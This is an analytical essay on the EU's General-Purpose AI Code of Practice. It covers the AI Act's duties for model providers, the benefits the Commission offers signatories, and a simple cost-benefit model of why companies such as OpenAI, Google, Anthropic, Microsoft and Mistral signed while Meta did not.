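# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: whether lighter regulation persuades AI companies to sign

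## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the role of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance by adhering to the Code, with less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved it another way. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, signed only one of the three chapters. Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a research briefing for the European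 Parliament).

Regulators have often offered easier treatment to companies that join a voluntary scheme, and the Commission made such an offer to some of the richest companies in the world. How much the offer influenced their decision to sign depends on what the AI Act still requires of companies that don't sign.

### Which models and companies the Act covers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The definition reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. It excludes models that a company uses only for research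 or prototyping before any release.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses training computation as a stand-in. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines gives a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large dataset takes about that much computation. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough to qualify. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

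The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is headquartered. Placing a model on the market includes offering it for download, providing it through a cloud service, or building it into an app. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for other people. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and it then has to document only its own changes.

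### What every provider owes

Article 53 contains the basic duties. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) or to national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
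- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the opt-outs of rightsholders who do not want their work mined for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Open-source developers get a partial exemption. A company need not prepare the two sets of documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The European Commission adds that such a company need not appoint an EU representative either, but that it loses the exemption if it charges for the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, those with systemic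 risk, whose providers must meet all the duties even if the licence is open.

### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

In the Act, systemic risk means risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must be able to spread at scale through the products built on them and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It can change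 the threshold as technology changes, and must do so when necessary.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission is deciding. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

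Article 55 sets out the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

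These terms are broad. The Act leaves it to codes of practice, and later to technical standards, to settle questions such as how many tests are enough and who decides that a remaining risk is acceptable.

### How the Code came about

*Article 56*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice covering at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Office may invite providers to help draft them, and civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work. A code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If one could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself through an implementing act, which is binding secondary legislation. Companies therefore had some reason to want a code completed even if they disliked the drafts.

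The Commission chose independent experts rather than AI companies to write the Code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the number of experts as 13. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small businesses, academics and rightsholders. Marcelin and Apraxine date the start of the work to July 2024 and report nearly 1,400 participants in the first round. Three drafts failed to satisfy the parties. The fourth and final version came out more than two months after the legal deadline, according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*.

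The result has twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, which Marcelin and Apraxine break down into 40 measures. They fall into three chapters, each with its own authors:

- Transparency serves the documentation duties of Article 53. Its main tool is a standard form on which a provider records the required facts about a model.
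- Copyright serves the duty to have a copyright policy, through five measures.
- Safety and Security serves Article 55, and concerns only the small number of companies whose models carry systemic risk. Such a company commits to a Safety and Security Framework, a document in which it explains how it will assess and limit those risks, and to evaluations that include adversarial testing and simulations.

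The copyright chapter shows how far the Code goes beyond the wording of the Act. The Act requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs. Signatories to the Code commit to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner does not want crawled, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable signals. Marcelin and Apraxine describe this as controversial. Robots.txt was not designed for copyright, and rightsholders find it too limited but have not agreed on a replacement. Legal uncertainty also leaves room for a provider to read the same article of the Act and build its policy differently.

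On 1 August 2025, one day before the fallback date, the Commission and the AI Board (a body with one representative from each member state) published their finding that the Code was adequate. This means that the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Signing does not automatically establish compliance, however. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, gets a "presumption of conformity": the authorities assume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The Code gives no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, states this in its preamble, which describes the legal effect of codes of practice as limited.

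The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power, under the 2024 text, to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The amended Article 56 keeps only the published assessment of adequacy, which the Commission now makes after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code. The preamble addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate.

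### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the chapter containing them took effect that day, but the article on fines for model providers did not. The Commission's powers of investigation are in a different chapter, which took effect on the general starting date, 2 August 2026. So for one year providers had legal duties that the AI Office had no formal means of enforcing.

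According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This extension applies to each model separately, so a provider can be fully bound for a newer model while still in transition for an older one.

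Several European industries called for a pause in the Act's implementation in 2025, and the Commission answered that July that the legal deadlines would stand. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed a large part of the Act, moving the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. It rewrites the points of Article 113 on either side of the one for general-purpose models but does not change that point, or the 2027 date for older models. All three dates for general-purpose models are still the ones that the legislators set in 2024.

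### A duty that does not depend on signing

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that neither adheres to a code nor complies with a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether those means are good enough. A company therefore has the same duties whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how it shows that it complies. The Commission applies this rule chapter by chapter. Because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

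The Code of Practice gives providers of general-purpose models a way to comply with legal duties that apply whether or not they sign. By contrast, most voluntary commitments in technology create duties only for the companies that join. The AI Act also provides for commitments of this ordinary kind, confusingly called codes of conduct. It imposes no obligations on minimal-risk systems, but their providers may join a code of conduct voluntarily, and those that decline break no rule and need not demonstrate compliance.

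The difference matters for what a signature can show. Economists use the term participation condition for the requirement that a company be better off joining a scheme than staying out. With a free-standing pledge, the company compares the cost of the promised measures with a cost of zero, and some benefit such as reputation has to make up the whole difference. With the Code, the cost of meeting the legal duties, call it D, is on both sides. Let S be the cost of proving compliance through the Code, X the cost of anything in the Code that goes further than the law, and A the cost of proving compliance by other means. Leaving reputation aside, signing is the cheaper choice when

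D + S + X < D + A, or simply S + X < A.

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, so even a modest reduction in the work of proving compliance could be enough to persuade it to sign. A long list of signatories is therefore weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the rules than it would be under a pledge, where companies would take on the duties only by signing.

Two of these quantities, X and A, are open to argument. Marcelin and Apraxine report that some representatives of model providers and other large technology companies criticised the Code for measures they consider beyond the scope of the Act, which implies that X is large. Others welcomed the final version as an improvement. A depends on how closely the Commission examines companies that stay out. The algebra also assumes that a company outside the Code actually incurs D. If the company expects no one to check,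 it may be tempted to do less than the law requires, and staying out of the Code becomes more like declining to sign a pledge. That temptation was strongest before August 2026, because the AI Office could not yet fine anyone, and the large developers first had to decide whether to sign during that period.

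## What the Commission offered to companies that signed

A week after publishing the Code, the European Commission asked companies to sign it. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it offered signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". It explained these benefits in an FAQ on signing and in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published the following day.

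To sign the Code, a senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company only has to fill in a form and email it to the AI Office. The European Commission set no deadline in the FAQ, but it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, so that the AI Office would know before the legal duties took effect which providers intended to follow the Code.

### The terms of the offer

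The European Commission's main promise, made in its guidelines, was to focus its enforcement for companies that adhere to the Code on monitoring that adherence (European Commission, 2025). This makes supervision easier to predict. Article 55 of the Act, for example, requires evaluations that use state-of-the-art methods, and a company and a regulator could disagree about which methods qualify. A signatory can instead work through the Code's list of measures, knowing that the AI Office will start from the same list. The Commission can still examine whether a signatory complies with the Act itself.

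The Commission also promised leniency to signatories that do not carry out all their commitments at once. The Code came out only about three weeks before the duties took effect, and some of its measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place. The Commission states in the FAQ that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider these signatories to have broken their commitments, and will treat them as acting in good faith. In a separate set of answers about the final Code, the Commission goes further, stating that the AI Office will not consider them to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". This stronger promise covers only the first year, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

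The vaguest benefit is trust. The Commission reasons that signatories will enjoy more trust from it and from "other stakeholders" because they are open about the measures they take. It can promise only its own trust, although it publishes the list of signatories, which customers and investors can read. Signatories also get a regular channel to the AI Office. According to the Commission, signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep the application of the Code consistent. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

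Fines are the one item on which the Act itself favours signatories over other companies. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
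- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk;
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission can fine a signatory only if the same conduct also breaches the Act. The 3 percent limit is based on turnover in the preceding financial year. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take into account any commitments the company made in a code of practice.

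Article 101 obliges the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code when it sets fines. The guidelines are more cautious, saying that the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the company has implemented them, depending on the circumstances. The two texts are compatible because the Commission can consider commitments without lowering the fine, and neither text contains a scale of discounts. A company that hasn't signed the Code can also receive some of the same consideration, since Article 101 covers commitments that a provider offers the Commission during a case. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported an expectation that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines, but the law only loosely supported the expectation of smaller fines.

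### What companies outside the Code should expect

A company that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office. The European Commission also expects it to explain how those measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. A company that does a gap analysis has to study the Code closely and justify each difference, which adds to the work of proving compliance without signing.

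Such companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that, under the guidelines, that life begins with the main training run, well before release. The Commission says the AI Office will need more detail from these companies, including about later modifications, because it will understand less about how they comply. It does not describe the extra requests as a penalty. The US administration, however, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, Bertuzzi reported.

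The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted a year after the Code, allow the Commission to request access to a model's source code, its weights (the learned parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may get every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the Commission can require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. These powers apply to signatories too. In 2025 the Commission suggested only that it might use such powers more often on companies that had not signed. For a company that guards its weights closely, avoiding one such request could matter more than a reduced fine.

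Extra requests can also extend the time the Commission has to fine a company. It has five years from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for documents or model access restarts the five years if it is part of an investigation into that conduct. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Companies that do not sign the Code still get some leniency. The AI Office has promised every provider a "collaborative, staged and proportionate approach". It also offered help to any company that needed time to adapt its procedures after August 2025, and promised special consideration for companies launching their first model with systemic risk.

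### What the Act guarantees and what the Commission can change

Under the Act, signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The other benefits, which are the focus on adherence, the good-faith treatment, the extra trust and the prospect of fewer requests, are enforcement policy. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw its guidelines based on experience.

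The Act requires companies that haven't signed the Code to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, but it doesn't mention a gap analysis. The powers to demand information and evaluate models cover every provider, and the Act doesn't entitle signatories to fewer requests than other companies. A signatory that receives many requests therefore can't point to a rule in the Act that the Commission has broken.

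A policy of treating signatories differently can be credible without legal force, because the AI Office has its own reasons to follow it. Checking a company against a familiar list probably takes less work than assessing a compliance programme the company designed itself. The AI Office also needs companies to sign future versions of the Code, and persuading them would be harder if current signatories felt cheated.

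### Why a code gives less protection than a standard

The Code gives companies less protection than a harmonised standard would. Paul, Weiss, a law firm advising companies on the guidelines, called it the only existing safe harbour. In the strict sense, a safe harbour protects a company from being found in breach as long as it takes certain steps, and the Code does not guarantee this.

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers, and the Commission needs good grounds to conclude otherwise. Suppose a company tests a model exactly as a standard prescribes, and the tests miss a dangerous capability. As far as the standard covers the duty to evaluate, the Commission has to start by assuming that the company complied. If the company followed the Code instead, that counts in its favour, but the Commission can weigh it against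 other evidence and decide that the tests fell short of the Act.

The right to rely on a code is also temporary. Under Article 53, it lasts "until a harmonised standard is published", and the European Commission calls the Code a temporary tool in its guidelines. If the Commission requests standards and the standards bodies deliver them late or do poor work, it can write common specifications itself. A company weighing the cost of new procedures in 2025 could not know how long it would be able to use the Code to show compliance.

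### Self-enforcing agreements

Economists have developed a theory of voluntary agreements, much of it about environmental treaties. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) states the premise that no international institution can make a sovereign country sign such a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must find it in its own interest to stay.

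The theory uses two tests, which economists applied in 1983 to price-fixing cartels. An agreement has *internal stability* if no member would gain by leaving, and *external stability* if no outsider would gain by joining. Let V(in, n) be what a company gets as one of n signatories, and V(out, n) what it gets outside the Code when n companies have signed. The tests are then:

- internal stability: V(in, n) ≥ V(out, n − 1) for every signatory;
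- external stability: V(out, n) ≥ V(in, n + 1) for every company outside.

The numbers change because a group of n shrinks to n − 1 when a company leaves and grows to n + 1 when one joins. An agreement can pass both tests without including everyone. The Code's list of signatories would be stable if every signatory preferred to stay and Meta preferred to remain outside. A signatory may withdraw at any time, so internal stability requires that each one still prefer to stay after signing.

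It should be easier to get companies to sign the Code than to get countries to join a climate treaty. A country that stays out of the treaty still benefits when others cut their emissions, so it is tempted to leave the cuts to them. The AI Act, however, binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, and the Commission reserves certain benefits for those that do. Staying out may even become less comfortable as more companies sign, because the AI Office can concentrate on the fewer that remain and the public can more easily see which they are.

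The simplest treaty models assume that countries are identical, so only the number of members matters. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies treaty theory to space debris, cites earlier work suggesting that differences in costs and benefits can allow larger stable groups. AI companies also differ greatly, so an offer that persuades one company to sign the Code may be too small to persuade another.

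### The participation condition

For an individual company, both tests come down to whether it does better inside the Code or outside. With A and S as before, A − S is the administrative saving from proving compliance through the Code. Let F be the reduction in expected fines and R the gain in reputation. X now stands for the cost of measures in the Code that the company would not otherwise take. The participation condition is

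(A − S) + F + R > X.

This version of X depends on the company as well as on the text of the Code. A measure that goes beyond the law adds no cost if the company already takes it for its own reasons. But X includes the cost of any legal duty that the company would have neglected if it hadn't signed. Companies may sign individual chapters, so each can make the comparison chapter by chapter.

The European Commission and the industry disagree about how much of a burden signing the Code adds. The Commission maintains that the Code imposes no burdens beyond the Act. If so, signing adds nothing for a company that fully intends to obey the law, and even a small saving in paperwork is reason enough to sign. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the final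 Code overly prescriptive and said it puts signatories under a heavier regulatory burden. The group acknowledged that the safety measures had become more streamlined, but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Andrews also describes specific commitments that could add to the burden, such as keeping web crawlers away from sites known for piracy and estimating when future models might exceed the highest risk tiers.

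The reduction in expected fines depends on how likely a fine is and how large it would be:

F = (chance of a fine outside × its size) − (chance of a fine inside × its size).

### A worked example

This example uses a large company with a turnover of €150 billion, an assumed round figure for a business of about Meta's size, and a small developer with a turnover of €20 million. It assumes that the yearly chance of a fine is 2 percent for a company outside the Code and 1 percent for a signatory, and that the fine would be 20 percent of the legal maximum outside the Code and 15 percent for a signatory. All four percentages are illustrations, and neither the Act nor the guidelines imply them.

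| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover (assumed) | €150 billion | €20 million |
| 3 percent of turnover | €4.5 billion | €600,000 |
| Maximum fine (the higher of 3 percent and €15 million) | €4.5 billion | €15 million |
| Expected yearly fine outside the Code | €18 million | €60,000 |
| Expected yearly fine for a signatory | €6.75 million | €22,500 |
| Reduction from signing (F) | €11.25 million | €37,500 |

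The benefit grows with turnover only above €500 million. Below that, 3 percent of turnover is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine stays at €15 million and F doesn't change. Above it, doubling the turnover doubles F. In this example, the large company gains 300 times as much as the small one.

Relative to its size, however, the small company gains more. Its €37,500 equals about sixteen hours of turnover, while the large company's €11.25 million equals about forty minutes. The Act's gentler rule for small firms, which applies the lower of the two limits, covers the fines in Article 99 but not those for providers of general-purpose models, according to CMS, another law firm. The small company could therefore be fined up to three quarters of its yearly turnover. The Commission would struggle to show that a fine near that level was proportionate, and the Court of Justice could reduce or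 cancel it, so €37,500 is probably too high an estimate.

Most of the benefit in the table depends on enforcement policy, because the Act does not promise companies that sign a lower chance of a fine. If signing reduced only the size of a fine and left its likelihood at 2 percent, the large company would save €4.5 million a year. The other €6.75 million comes from the lower likelihood.

Suppose that the Code saves the large company €5 million a year in paperwork and requires extra measures costing €30 million. The paperwork savings and lower expected fines are together worth €16.25 million, so the company signs only if the boost to its reputation is worth more than the remaining €13.75 million. Suppose that the small company saves €50,000 and spends €60,000 on extra measures. It would sign even without any boost to its reputation, because the reduction in expected fines covers the €10,000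 difference.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If both chances of a fine were ten times as high, F for the large company would be €112.5 million, and it would sign even without considering its reputation. The calculation also leaves out the loss from having a model kept off the market, which could exceed any fine. The Commission can order this before formal proceedings begin in urgent cases, where it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. A company that thinks signing makes such an order less likely has a further reason to sign.

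For the first year, though, F was zero for everyone, because the Commission could not yet fine any provider. It announced in the guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines to enforce compliance against providers "not fully compliant on that date". A company that corrected its failings by then had little reason to expect a fine for them. On the figures above, the large company would have needed a reputational gain of more than €25 million to sign during that year, and the small one would also have needed some reputational gain.

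There was no deadline for signing, so a company that cared only about fines could have waited until July 2026 to sign and lost nothing. It would, however, have missed the first public list of signatories and a year of close cooperation with the AI Office, which the Commission offered in particular to signatories so that they could keep releasing models in the EU without delays. The promise not to reproach signatories for incomplete work was worth less than it sounds, because it covered the same year in which the AI Office could not have fined them anyway. A company's reasons for signing in July 2025 therefore had to be lower administrative costs, reputation and good relations with its new regulator.

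## The companies that signed the whole Code

Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission listed xAI separately because the company had signed only the safety chapter.

The total of 26 signatories overstates how persuasive the offer was, because many of them had little at stake. The European Commission published their names without describing what they make, so the table's grouping, which is based on their best-known models, is approximate and unofficial.

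| Group | Companies on the first list | Still listed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most advanced models | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | All six |
| Developers of smaller or more specialised models | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Fastweb, IBM, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer | All ten |
| Firms with no widely known general-purpose model | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Dweve, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Open Hippo, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing | Dweve and Open Hippo |

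Firms without a general-purpose model could sign because the European Commission accepts any "potential future provider". Lighter supervision can hardly explain why they did, since they have no duties under this part of the Act and therefore no compliance to simplify or fines to reduce. They only had to send an email to appear on a public list beside Google and OpenAI.

Under the Code, most of the smaller developers only have to complete the documentation form and follow the copyright measures. A company without a systemic-risk model may also sign the safety chapter, but the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The six developers of the most advanced models gave up the most by signing, so their decisions are the best test of whether lighter regulation persuades companies to sign.

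### Changes to the list in 2026

The list grew slowly at first. By April 2026 the European Commission had added Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French software company, bringing the list to 28 names. Re-inventa had also replaced Re-AuditIA, possibly because the firm had changed its name.

On 1 August 2026, the day before it gained the power to fine providers, the European Commission listed only 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. Eight names had gone from the list since April: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. Only one name, AI Studio Delta, was new. The list still had the same 21 names in September.

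Neither the Commission nor the firms appear to have publicly explained the eight departures. The firms may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed those that provide no model before it began enforcing the rules. Some may even still be signatories, because the Commission lists only companies that agree to be listed. Removal by the Commission seems most likely, since none of the eight has a widely known general-purpose model, but this is a guess.

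The drop from 28 to 21 is therefore weak evidence that AI developers were losing interest. All sixteen developers in the first two rows of the table stayed on the list as the Commission's power to fine took effect. Any of them could have left beforehand if they had found the Code more burdensome than useful. Their staying is only modest evidence that they were satisfied, though, because a well-known company that withdrew just before enforcement began would have drawn attention.

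Meta is the most prominent Western developer missing from the list. Apple and Nvidia, which also develop models, are not on it either, and no Chinese developer is. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed. Chinese companies could sign on the same terms as American ones, and their reasons for not signing are unclear. A company with few staff or assets in Europe may doubt that the Commission could collect a fine from it, in which case a promise of gentler enforcement gives it little reason to sign.

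### The reasons the large developers gave

The Commission promoted the Code mainly by promising legal certainty and simpler compliance. The large developers mostly talked about other things, which suggests that these benefits were not their main reasons for signing.

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, a day after the Code came out, that it intended to sign. It was the second leading developer to commit, after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* describes the Code as a framework for complying with the Act, but most of the announcement covers the company's business plans, including data centres, ChatGPT in Estonian secondary schools, national funds for start-ups and partnerships with governments. The company asked for compliance to be as simple as possible on behalf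 of Europe's start-ups and smaller businesses, and said investors in infrastructure need long-term certainty.

OpenAI would sign only if the AI Board approved the current version of the Code as adequate, and this condition is a better clue to its motives. Without that approval, a company could not rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have signed anyway, so the condition suggests that OpenAI cared about the Code's legal use. The condition also protected OpenAI against late changes to the text, which suggests that OpenAI cared about the content too.

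OpenAI and Mistral committed about a week before the Commission issued its formal invitation and its guidelines on enforcement. They already knew that the Commission was promising less administrative work and more legal certainty, because it had said so when it published the Code. But they could not yet read the guidelines, and OpenAI's condition did not refer to them.

Anthropic made more of a case for the Code itself. It argued that the industry needs rules that hold companies accountable for documenting how they identify, assess and mitigate risks, and it singled out catastrophic risks such as those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It mainly asked for flexibility, because methods for assessing these risks are still developing and it had revised its own safety policy several times in less than two years as it learned from experience. It did not mention legal certainty or the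 cost of compliance.

Google announced its decision on 30 July, and sounded the least enthusiastic. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said it hoped the Code would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools as they become available. It then warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and named three worries:

- departures from EU copyright law;
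- steps that slow down approvals;
- requirements that expose trade secrets.

Google nevertheless signed the whole Code, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported. It could have opted out of the section on copyright, which it had complained about among other things, but it would then have had to demonstrate compliance on copyright some other way. Google evidently thought it was better to sign in full, whether for that reason or because a partial signature would have looked bad. It also noted that other companies, including American ones, were signing, so it may not have wanted to be an exception.

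Microsoft came closest to mentioning what the Commission offered signatories. On 18 July its president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft would probably sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Two weeks later Nanna-Louise Linde, its head of European government affairs, confirmed the decision in a post that CIO Dive (2025) quoted. She said that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models, support AI in Europe and demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU law". She added that the Act was complex and would benefit from simplification. The Code is meant for demonstrating compliance, but Linde was referring to Microsoft's record and did not say that signing would save the company work.

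### Mistral's signature and the call for a delay

Mistral, a French company, was the first leading developer to commit to the Code. About a week earlier, it had asked the Commission to postpone the rules that the Code helps companies meet.

The request came in an open letter of 3 July 2025, in which the heads of 46 companies and associations called for a two-year "clock-stop" on major parts of the Act, including the duties for general-purpose models due to start in August. The signatories also included Airbus, Lufthansa and the chip-machine maker ASML, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The companies wanted enforcement to wait until practical standards and guidance were in place, Silicon Canals reported. Black Forest Labs joined the call, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025),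 and it too later signed the Code. The Commission declined to delay the Act, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* noted.

A company can reasonably ask for a delay and then sign the Code. A delay would have removed the cost of the legal duties, D in the earlier formula, for two years. When the Commission refused, Mistral had to bear D whether or not it signed, and could choose only how to demonstrate compliance. One complaint in the letter was the lack of guidance, and the Code supplied some. A company much smaller than Google also has fewer lawyers to design a compliance programme, so a ready-made one should save it more relative to its size.

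Of the five companies, Mistral therefore fits the Commission's theory best, but this is an inference from its situation. No public statement has surfaced in which Mistral explains why it signed. Patriotism, customers in European governments or a wish to influence later versions of the Code could also have contributed to the decision.

### How much the companies already did

OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that the Code resembled their existing practice. OpenAI wrote that signing "reinforces" measures it had introduced over several years. In 2023 it published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it releases its most capable models safely, and it updated the framework in April 2025. It also reports on the capabilities and risks of its major models and has outside experts test them. Anthropic wrote that the Safety and Security Frameworks in the Code build on its own Responsible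 Scaling Policy.

The cost of extra measures (X) under the safety chapter was therefore probably low for these two companies, and even a small saving in paperwork could have persuaded them to sign. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI was still comparing its practices with the Code a year later, setting out how its safety, security and transparency work matched it as enforcement approached.

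This explanation works less well for copyright, because neither company listed copyright measures among its existing practices, yet both signed that chapter. Their existing safety policies also differ from the Code's commitments, because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, while a regulator monitors what signatories promised. Google and Microsoft did not describe their existing safety work in their announcements, so there is little evidence in them of how much the two companies had to change.

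Public announcements are weak evidence of motive. Companies write them for customers, investors and governments, and few would want to tell those readers that they signed to get easier supervision. It may therefore have mattered even though hardly anyone mentioned it. OpenAI's condition and Google's refusal to opt out of the copyright chapter are stronger evidence, because each was a choice about the terms of signing.

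### What changed between the third draft and the final text

Companies spent months commenting on drafts of the Code, and by July 2025 the drafters had removed some of what the companies disliked. The third draft, published in March, had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. The final Code has 12. The Code changed less than this drop suggests, because drafters can merge two commitments without weakening either, but some of the changes were substantial.

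The clearest concession concerned training data that a company obtains from someone else. Under the second draft, signatories would have made reasonable efforts to assess whether such datasets complied with copyright law, including checks before signing a contract. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the third draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the material had obeyed robots.txt. The drafters deleted the measure from the final Code, the firm reported in a later comparison.

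The third draft of the Code weakened the requirement to disclose copyright policies publicly, according to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain. Signatories would previously have had to tell the public about their copyright policies and how they respect opt-outs. The third draft only encouraged them to publish a summary, and made them deal with rightsholders individually on the rest. The European Commission (2025) kept the summary optional in the final text. Companies had won this point four months before they had to decide whether to sign.

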